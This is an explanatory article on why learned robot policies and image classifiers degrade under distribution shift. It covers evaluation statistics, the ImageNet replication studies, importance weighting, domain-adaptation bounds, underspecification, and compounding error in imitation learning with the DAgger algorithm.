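# Why learned robot and machine-learning policies fail after small changes in conditions, and why outside testers find failures that developers miss

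## Learned policies and the conditions they are tested in

A learned policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. It is derived from data instead of written by an engineer. Learned policies move robot arms, play video games and steer some driverless cars. Many do well in their developers' tests but fail far more often after a change that a person would find minor. Engineers call this brittleness, and it remains common. *VLS* (2026), a paper on correcting robot policies while they run, reports that even mild changes in clutter, object layout or the surface under the objects can sharply degrade a policy that learned by imitation.

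Fauna Robotics, a startup that Amazon acquired in March 2026, had trained a policy to get its robots up off the ground. The policy mostly worked across a range of floors. In one office, the only new condition was a textured carpet, and its extremely high friction interfered with the way the robot got up and moved around. Josh Merel, the company's co-founder, described the problem on a June 2026 panel covered by Manufacturing Dive. He said the team then bought a lot of carpets to learn which ones caused trouble.

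### How developers train and score a policy

A policy is a function π(a | o, l) that gives the probability of each possible action a, given recent observations o and, for many robots, an instruction l in words. Developers obtain policies in two main ways.

In behaviour cloning, people demonstrate the task, often by controlling the robot remotely, and record each camera image with the action taken. Training adjusts the policy to copy the recorded actions. *HyperVLA* (2025) writes the penalty as (â − a)², where a is the recorded action and â is the predicted one. A situation absent from the recordings adds nothing to the penalty, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network extrapolates. Reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The policy acts by trial and error, a program scores the results with a numerical reward, and training favours actions that raise the expected total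 reward. Much of this happens in simulation because current algorithms often need too many attempts, or are too unsafe, to learn from scratch in the real world, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further by behaviour cloning on large collections of robot demonstrations. The 2026 thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes VLAs as the most capable policies for handling objects, but still much less reliable than humans.

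Developers score a policy by running rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed, but observers can disagree about what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table for a few seconds and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them scored the rollout as a failure and the third as a success.

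The score also depends on the conditions in which the rollouts take place. The training distribution describes the situations the training data came from and how often each occurred. The deployment distribution describes the situations the system meets in use and their frequencies. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Standard machine-learning methods assume there is no shift. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) call this assumption often unrealistic. Developers mostly test in the conditions they trained for, called the nominal conditions. To learn how the system performs in other conditions, they need to change one or more conditions deliberately, which is called a perturbation.

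### Four kinds of shift

Kirk and colleagues use driving to distinguish several kinds of change. Night or rain changes the camera images. A different road surface changes how the car responds to the same steering and braking. A different city changes where the journey starts. Beyond these examples, the policy's own actions shift the conditions it faces.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a change in what the sensors deliver. The policy tested had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. With other objects in view, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts. When another red object was in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and most of the failures happened because it did not grasp the cup.

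Some changes of this sort have little effect. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) cut the average light on a small robot arm's workspace from 519 lux to 45 and ran four policies ten times each at both levels. No policy changed by more than one success in ten. The likely reason, as the title suggests, is that the camera compensated for the dimmer light, so a large change in the room became a much smaller one in the image. Eighty rollouts are too few to rule out a larger effect, and the paper gives a probability of 0.19 to an average drop in success rate of ten points or more. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a simulation benchmark, also found that lighting had little effect on π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, while covering the robot's wrist camera left it with a success rate of 2%.

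Changes in how the world responds to a robot are harder to notice because they may not alter the image. In *Force2Act*, Murugan, Zhao and Duan (2026) had a real arm push a block against a wall until the block stood upright. All the demonstrations used a 0.116 kg block. An existing policy called ACP, which learns from demonstrations how stiffly the arm should hold its course, succeeded in 18 of 20 rollouts with that block but only 3 of 20 with a 0.418 kg block. Its stiffness reproduced the demonstrated interaction, but the heavier block needed more force. The researchers' own policy, which scales its planned force to the load it measures, succeeded in 19 of 20 rollouts with the lighter block and 20 of 20 with the heavier one. The researchers trained both policies and had an interest in the comparison, but ACP also got worse as blocks grew heavier in their simulations, and basic mechanics explains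 why.

The starting state can matter as much. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two policies fold a T-shirt from five fixed starting arrangements, running each policy five times from each arrangement. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another. Their overall scores were 72% and 80%, but a different mix of starting arrangements would have produced quite different scores for the same two policies. In *MolmoSpaces*, π0.5 succeeded less often as the arm's joints started farther from their default positions.

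The remaining kind of shift can occur even when the room stays the same. Each action affects the next observation, so a policy's inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. If a driving policy steers a little wide, it next receives a view of the road that careful human drivers seldom recorded, and it may steer worse from there. This growth of small mistakes is called compounding error.

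Real changes often combine these kinds. Raising a table by a few centimetres changes both the image and the movement the arm has to make. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by their effect instead of their cause. A change is visual if the images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently, and it can be several of these at once. After a purely visual change the old action would still work, so a policy that fails must have depended on something irrelevant to the task. A behavioural change requires a different action, which the policy may never have learned.

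It is hard to predict which changes will harm a policy's performance. Vincent and colleagues changed colours in five simulated tasks and ran 1,000 rollouts per task before and after. Changing the object's colour greatly reduced performance in two tasks and had little effect in two others. In one of the two tasks where performance fell, the floor also changed colour. In the fifth task they changed only the wall's colour, which also had little effect. They could not clearly explain the difference.

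### Success in use as a weighted average

Suppose one can divide everything a system meets in use into conditions, so that each rollout takes place in exactly one of them. Write q(c) for the share of use that falls in condition c, and s(c) for the success rate in that condition. Then

success in use = Σ q(c) × s(c), summed over all conditions c.

The same average appears in several fields. Kirk and colleagues define a policy's expected return over a distribution of "contexts", where a context is whatever stays fixed during one attempt, such as the level of a game or the patient in a course of treatment. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) call the weights q the operational profile. They divide the input space into small cells and weight each cell's robustness by that profile. Situations that the policy's own actions create during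 a rollout affect s(c) and don't get separate weights.

Take a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in nominal conditions, which make up 90% of use, and 20% of the time in one other condition, say a heavy block, which makes up the remaining 10%. Its success in use is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

A developer's test has weights too, which are the shares of test rollouts run in each condition. If the developer never tests the heavy block, that condition gets zero weight, nominal conditions get all of it, and the developer reports 95%. This figure can be honest and correctly calculated, but it applies to a different mix of conditions.

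The drop of 7.5 points in success means 12.5 failures per hundred rollouts instead of 5, and 8 of the 12.5 come from the heavy block, which the tests left out. If the heavy block made up only 1% of use, success in use would be 94.25%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference in the average. Whether that is reassuring depends on how serious a failure is, which the formula doesn't measure, since a dropped spoon and a collision each count as one failed rollout.

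A blind spot is a condition that occurs in use, causes failure and is missing from the developer's tests. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, used the term slightly more narrowly, for errors that come from a mismatch between the training environment and the real world. Their example is a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. If the policy's inputs have no feature for an ambulance, the policy can't distinguish a street with one from a street without one, and the car drives on when it should pull over. Further training in that simulator would not help. They also point out that a single unacceptable action is enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones can prove it safe, because another real situation with the same inputs may require a different action.

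The Manufacturing Dive report describes a failure caused by a condition nobody would have thought to list, the age of the shipping labels. Ultra Robotics tested a sorting robot for a couple of weeks and found that it worked perfectly. At the customer's site, the robot's suction gripper tore the label off the first package. Labels take time to stick, and the ones in the laboratory had been on their boxes for two to four weeks.

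Random sampling from actual use would weight each condition correctly on average, but a small sample can still miss a condition entirely. If a condition makes up 10% of use, ten random rollouts have a 35% chance of missing it. If it makes up 1%, even fifty rollouts have a 61% chance of missing it.

### How much a few rollouts can show

Robot tests are usually small because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and hardware overheats or breaks. The newsletter Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials with six robots.

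A success rate from so few attempts is uncertain even for the conditions tested, and this uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% or more of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The chip company NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 rollouts, for which the interval runs from about 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 rollouts at the same observed rate, the interval shrinks to between 88.0% and 91.8%.

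With ten rollouts there is very little to go on. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses a slightly different method, gives an interval of 60% to 98% for nine successes in ten. A perfect ten out of ten gives 72% to 100%, so a flawless demonstration is compatible with a policy that fails a quarter of the time. As a rough rule, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

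where s is the observed success rate and n the number of rollouts. Because n sits under a square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026), the paper on NVIDIA's simulation benchmark, puts the margin near a 50% success rate at about 30 points either way for ten rollouts and 10 points for a hundred. Comparing two policies takes more still: *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a 60% policy from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each.

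All of this concerns chance variation within the conditions that the tester sampled. Vincent and colleagues state that their own bounds hold only for the environment that the rollouts came from, and only if that environment does not change during the test. Sunset halfway through the test would be enough to violate this assumption. In the worked example above, a developer who ran 10,000 rollouts in nominal conditions and saw 95% succeed would have an interval of roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. Success in use would still be 87.5%, because the extra rollouts make the estimate more precise only for nominal conditions.

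Testers can learn more from a few rollouts in the right condition. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of their shirt-folding policies after their laboratory was reorganised. The policy had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four of the original starting arrangements. They ran eight more, two from each arrangement, and all eight failed. If the success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

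## Image classifiers tested again on newly collected photographs

An image classifier assigns a label such as "goldfish" or "throne" to a photograph. It takes no actions, so its mistakes can't affect its later inputs, and a test can use thousands of photographs instead of a few dozen rollouts. This lets researchers measure the effect of a small shift much more precisely than they can with robots.

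The image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were long the standard tests for image classifiers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and most researchers report accuracy on its validation set of 50,000 photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten categories and much smaller images. By 2019 researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years, which raised the obvious worry that the best models had adapted to those particular test images.

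### Rebuilding the tests

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of one category and selected the images that belonged to it. The grids also contained some original ImageNet photographs for comparison, and at least ten workers saw each image. The researchers then drew ten new images per category, matching the originals on selection frequency, which is the share of workers who selected an image. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students labelled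 them.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best ImageNet model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, an early deep network. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss equaled about five years of progress in the field.

They split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

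L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here S is the old test set and D the distribution it came from, while S′ and D′ are their new counterparts. The last bracket is chance variation in the new sample, which is at most about one point either way with 10,000 images. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. If that were the main cause, later models should have gained little on the new images. In fact the ranking of models hardly changed, and on ImageNet the results followed

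new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. This left the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, as the leading explanation. Recht and colleagues did note that tuning could still have cost every model a similar amount, which their data could not rule out.

The method of choosing images changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three new test sets contained correctly labelled photographs. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes two test sets besides the matched one, all drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original level on the matched set and 3.2 points below it on a set limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. On a set of the most frequently selected images in each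 category, it was 2.1 points above the original level.

### A bias in the matching

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) described a flaw in the matching step. Ten workers' answers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Suppose an image from ImageNet and one from the Flickr pool both score 0.75. ImageNet's makers had already removed most doubtful images, so the ImageNet image's true value is probably higher than 0.75. The Flickr pool still contains many doubtful images, so the Flickr image's score is more likely to be too high. Matching on the scores therefore tends to pair an easier old image with a harder new one, even though the errors in the scores average out to zero.

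Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins match the two-headed ones on the recorded flips, but another ten flips would show the difference.

More workers per image would reduce the bias. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the new test set behaves like a mixture. A share n/(n + α + β) of its images follows ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool's. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. In their illustration, with ten workers and α = β = 2, 29% of the new set would follow the unfiltered pool's distribution.

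They then showed both sets of photographs to 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that a photograph matched its label, was 85.2% for the ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the sets had not matched on this measure. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point accuracy gap remained. This estimate depends on a statistical model of the workers' choices, but a different correction with other assumptions gave 4.6 points. They also suspected that unmodelled differences between individual workers might explain some of the remainder.

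I would not read this as a full acquittal of the classifiers.

 

Most of the drop came from images that people also found slightly less clear, but a 4.5-point fall in selection frequency lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 points. The correction also reduced the slope of the line relating new-test accuracy to old-test accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, so better models no longer had an extra advantage on the new images. A slope near 1 is still evidence against heavy tuning to the old test, because each point gained on that test came with about a point on the new one.

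*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 23.85% of the new ImageNet images have two valid labels and 24.03% have more than two. The standard score accepts only one, so a model that names another object in the picture gets no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found more images with multiple valid labels in the new set than in the old one and attributes a substantial part of the drop to them. Workers may be less likely to select cluttered images, so this explanation may overlap with Engstrom and colleagues', and the two effects can't simply be added.

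### Weighting old results to fit new conditions

Engstrom and colleagues' correction estimates what accuracy would have been with a different mix of images. Shimodaira set out a general statistical method for this in 2000. It applies to covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the right answer for each input stays the same. If the right answers change too, as they would if people began to use the word "throne" differently, researchers call it concept shift, and the method no longer works.

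The method, called importance weighting, gives each example x the weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x),

where p_train(x) is how often x occurs in the training distribution and p_deploy(x) is how often it occurs in use. An example that is five times as common in use counts five times.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test photographs from the training distribution, 900 taken in daylight and 100 at dusk. The classifier gets 96% of the daylight photographs right and 70% of the dusk ones, which gives 93.4% overall. In use, half of the photographs will be taken at dusk. The weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for daylight and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for dusk, and the weighted accuracy is

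(900 × 0.96 × 0.556 + 100 × 0.70 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.83.

The developer gets the right estimate of 83% without collecting any new photographs. But half of that estimate depends on only 100 photographs, so the margin of error grows from about 1.5 points to about 4.5. The developer also has to know the weights, which are difficult to estimate when x is a whole image instead of a choice between daylight and dusk.

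Now suppose that 10% of the photographs in use are taken at night and the developer has none. For night photographs, p_train(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined, and there are no test results to multiply by it. If the other 90% is split evenly between daylight and dusk, true accuracy could be anywhere from 74.7%, if the classifier gets every night photograph wrong, to 84.7%, if it gets every one right. The old data can't narrow this range, just as a developer's tests can't measure performance in conditions the developer overlooked.

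Developers can use the same weights in training, so that examples that are common in use count more. Shimodaira showed that this matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit the true relationship everywhere. Given enough data, a sufficiently flexible model would not need weights to learn the right answer for each kind of input that its training data include.

### A limit on error in a new domain

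Without weights, a developer can still ask how bad the error could get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for classifiers that choose between two labels. They call the training distribution and its labelling rule the source, S, and the new ones the target, T. For any classifier h in the class H that the developer is choosing from,

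ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the error rate in the new domain. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is the error rate in the old domain, which ordinary testing estimates.

The second term measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers of this kind. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate in each domain, and the largest possible difference between those two rates, across all such pairs, is ½ d(S, T). A developer can approximate d without labels by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If even a good classifier can't separate them, d is small.

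The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the two domains that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and training on the old data alone can't be expected to work.

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. In the new domain, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate exceeds the rate in the old domain by at most ½ d(S, T), and the old-domain rate is at most the error of h plus the error of h* in that domain. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

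If the old error is 5%, half the divergence is 20% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 28%, but it could also be 4%. The developer usually can't check λ, because that takes labelled examples from the new domain.

Estimating d from samples adds another term:

4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is. With 50,000 images from each domain and a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a large network, this term is above 80. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then gives no useful number. It remains useful for identifying what has to be small for a transfer to succeed.

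### When accuracy on old and new data rises together

The ImageNet results were much more regular than this theory requires. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on old and new data across many kinds of shift. For 219 ImageNet models tested on Recht and colleagues' new photographs, a straight line relating old accuracy to new accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy, after a standard rescaling of both axes. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but seldom off it. Similar lines appeared for satellite images from later years and for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, although the wildlife results were less regular.

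Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty, and let the chance of a correct answer depend on the gap between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Applying the inverse of Φ to the accuracies, which is the rescaling that Miller and colleagues used, makes old and new accuracy a linear function of each other. If the new images are harder by the same amount for everyone, all models move down by the same distance on that scale. The reported accuracies come close to this: the best ImageNet model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31, despite their very different starting points.

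A developer could use such a line to predict performance in new conditions from the ordinary test score. The 2022 paper *Agreement-on-the-Line* extends this method by using how often pairs of models agree with each other, which doesn't require labels for the new data.

The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue slides from a hospital not used in training. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the line explained 93%.

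The relationship between accuracy on the old and new distributions can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had made geographic region a misleading clue to the label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the old distribution had lower accuracy on the new one. Without the corrupted labels, the usual positive relationship returned. That corruption rate is extreme, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens in practice.

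Miller and colleagues' theory also assumes that the shift is independent of the models being tested. Someone who studies a model and then looks for conditions that break it violates this assumption, so the line may not predict well what that person will find.

### Equal scores from different models

The tissue classifiers had similar test scores but performed very differently at a new hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is common. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers can't use the score to choose among these models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

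The simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a D of 2 days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and about 5% with the second.

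D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and other chance elements of training. The researchers also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested both groups on distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

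| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would differ by roughly 11 points. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the distorted ones.

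However, all 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, with an average drop of 56 points, so the choice of seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Underspecification matters more when only some of the candidate models would be good enough, as with the tissue slides.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a medical system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. Ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training performed similarly on photographs from types of camera used in training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. There were fewer of these photographs, but a statistical test suggested that this did not explain the difference.

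The cause is related to a limit of importance weighting, which can't correct for cases that never appear in the training data. If the training data contain no cases in which a useful cue and a shortcut point to different answers, a model can rely on either and get the same score. Testing on more data of the same kind won't show which one it uses. A developer can instead test candidate models under specific perturbations before choosing one. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes another approach and examines how models with similar validation accuracy represent images internally. It links heavily compressed representations to overspecialisation in the training distribution.

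### Current vision models

The 2019 results are for models from 2018 and earlier, and vision models have improved greatly since. In 2020, BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. Many current models are trained on very large collections of web images and can classify photographs given only the category names, without training on ImageNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results for a model of this kind on a wide range of image and video tests.

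The confidence scores of current models also tend to be a better guide to when they are wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older models became much less well calibrated on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, while the calibration of current models remained stable. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong often, but a system that uses it can respond to low confidence, for instance by asking a person to check.

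It is harder to say how well these models handle conditions absent from their training data. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen sketches, snow and pixelated pictures, so a test that was outside the training distribution in 2019 may be inside it now. *LAION-C* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for such models, describes the extent of their generalisation as underexplored.

Researchers still use the older tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes Recht and colleagues' ImageNet photographs in its evaluation of vision-language models. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) uses ObjectNet and several altered versions of ImageNet to test a method for detecting when a classifier is confidently wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still lists distribution shift as an occasional cause of unacceptable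 errors.

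## A driving policy that drifts away from its demonstrations

Unlike an image classifier, a driving policy affects its own later inputs, so its mistakes can compound. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when a policy learns by copying an expert, the gap between its performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length. A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon tested a remedy in a video game.

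### The Super Tux Kart experiment

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a policy to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. A person drove laps of one track while the researchers recorded the game images and the joystick position, a number from −1 to 1. Each lap supplied about 1,000 pairs of image and joystick position. The kart moved at a fixed speed, so the policy only had to steer. Five times a second, it computed the steering as a weighted sum of the colour values in a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then puts it back in the centre of the track. The researchers scored the policy by its average number of falls per lap.

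The policy that copied the person's steering kept falling off the track, and more laps of demonstration did not help. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports three or four falls per lap and rules out two common causes. The weighted sum was complex enough for the task, because it could predict the person's steering with small error. The policy had not merely memorised its training images either, since its error on held-out images was close to its training error. It therefore did well by the usual standard for a classifier, which is performance on new examples from the training distribution.

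Because the person drove well, the recorded laps were all very similar and hardly ever showed the track from its edge. Once a small steering error took the kart off its usual line, the policy had few examples to copy, and its errors compounded. The track, speed and game were the same as in training, so the policy's own errors caused the distribution shift.

Ross and colleagues saw a similar failure in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle. The copied policy often ended up right against one. No demonstration contained that situation, so the policy stayed there. Again, more demonstrations did not help.

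### Why the cost can grow with the square of the time

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for every step the kart spends off the track. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π, and π* for the expert. Let ε be the average chance per step that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates this number. Then

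J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the proof takes four steps.

1. Start the policy and the expert in the same situation, with the same chance events to come. As long as the policy chooses the expert's actions, both follow the same path and pay the same costs. Any extra cost therefore requires a disagreement somewhere along the expert's path.
2. The chance of a disagreement averages ε per step, so the chance of at least one in T steps is at most Tε.
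3. After the first disagreement the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about its behaviour there. At worst it pays 1 for every remaining step, which is at most T in total.
4. An extra cost of at most T, with a probability of at most Tε, comes to at most T²ε.

The worst case is a task in which a mistake can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calculates the expected number of errors in this case. If the policy has probability ε of making a mistake at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). That step and all later ones, up to the last step T, then count as errors, for a total of T − t + 1. The expected number of errors is the sum over all t of this total multiplied by its probability. With ε = 0.001, the results are as follows.

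| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected cost if a mistake is permanent | Expected cost if a mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1 |

The policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time in both rows, but making the task ten times longer multiplies the cost by about 75. The bound gives 10 and 1,000 for the two lengths, which is two to three times too high.

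A better way of learning from the same recordings can't always avoid this. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites a proof that, in the worst case, the shortfall of any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations grows with T². Doing better requires assuming more about the task or changing how the data are collected.

### Collecting corrections where the policy goes

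Ross and colleagues changed the data collection. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset D.
2. Choose any starting policy π̂₁.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 8 for rounds i = 1 to N.
4. Form a mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, which uses the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learned policy's action otherwise. Usually β₁ = 1, so that the first round is an ordinary demonstration. In the simplest version, β is 0 in every later round.
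5. Run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times, and record the situations it meets.
6. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and store the situations with the answers as Dᵢ.
7. Add Dᵢ to D.
8. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
9. After N rounds, return whichever learned policy did best in validation.

The key step is line 6, where the learned policy determines which situations enter the dataset and the expert supplies the right action for each. If the policy drifts to the edge of the track, the next round of training includes views from the edge and the steering that leads back. Line 7 keeps the old data, so the policy does not lose what it learned earlier.

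With one lap of data per round, the Super Tux Kart policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, a method from the 2010 paper that mixes successive policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger easily beat plain copying but did not master the game. Its policy covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Halving β each round raised this to 3,030, possibly because the expert's occasional actions freed Mario from obstacles, which made the data more varied.

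DAgger helped much less where mistakes had little influence on later inputs. Ross and colleagues also trained policies to read handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous predicted letter as an extra input. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change. Policies trained the ordinary way identified 83.6% of the characters, and those trained with DAgger identified 85.5%.

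### What DAgger guarantees and what it demands

For at least one of the policies trained along the way, the expected cost satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant,

provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in the developer's class on the situations from all N rounds. Unlike the earlier ε, it measures error where the learned policies actually go.

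The number u is the largest increase in total cost that can result when the policy takes a single action that differs from the expert's and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with the expert in control for the whole task and handing over one more step at a time to the learned policy. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, so T handovers add at most uTε.

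If the expert can always get back to the usual path within five steps, u is at most 5. With T = 1,000 and an error of 0.001, uTε is 5, while T²ε is 1,000. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. Bagnell adds that T should stand for how long the effects of one mistake can last, not the number of decisions. This time is short on Star Track, the track used in the experiment, because the game returns a fallen kart to the centre.

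The guarantee also requires ε_N to be small. It may not be, because a single policy now has to handle both the middle of the track and the edges, which may make the supervised learning problem too hard. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss function, or another learning method with a similar guarantee. Bagnell acknowledges that the formal results cover only some kinds of learner, such as linear predictors, but reports that DAgger works remarkably well with other learners.

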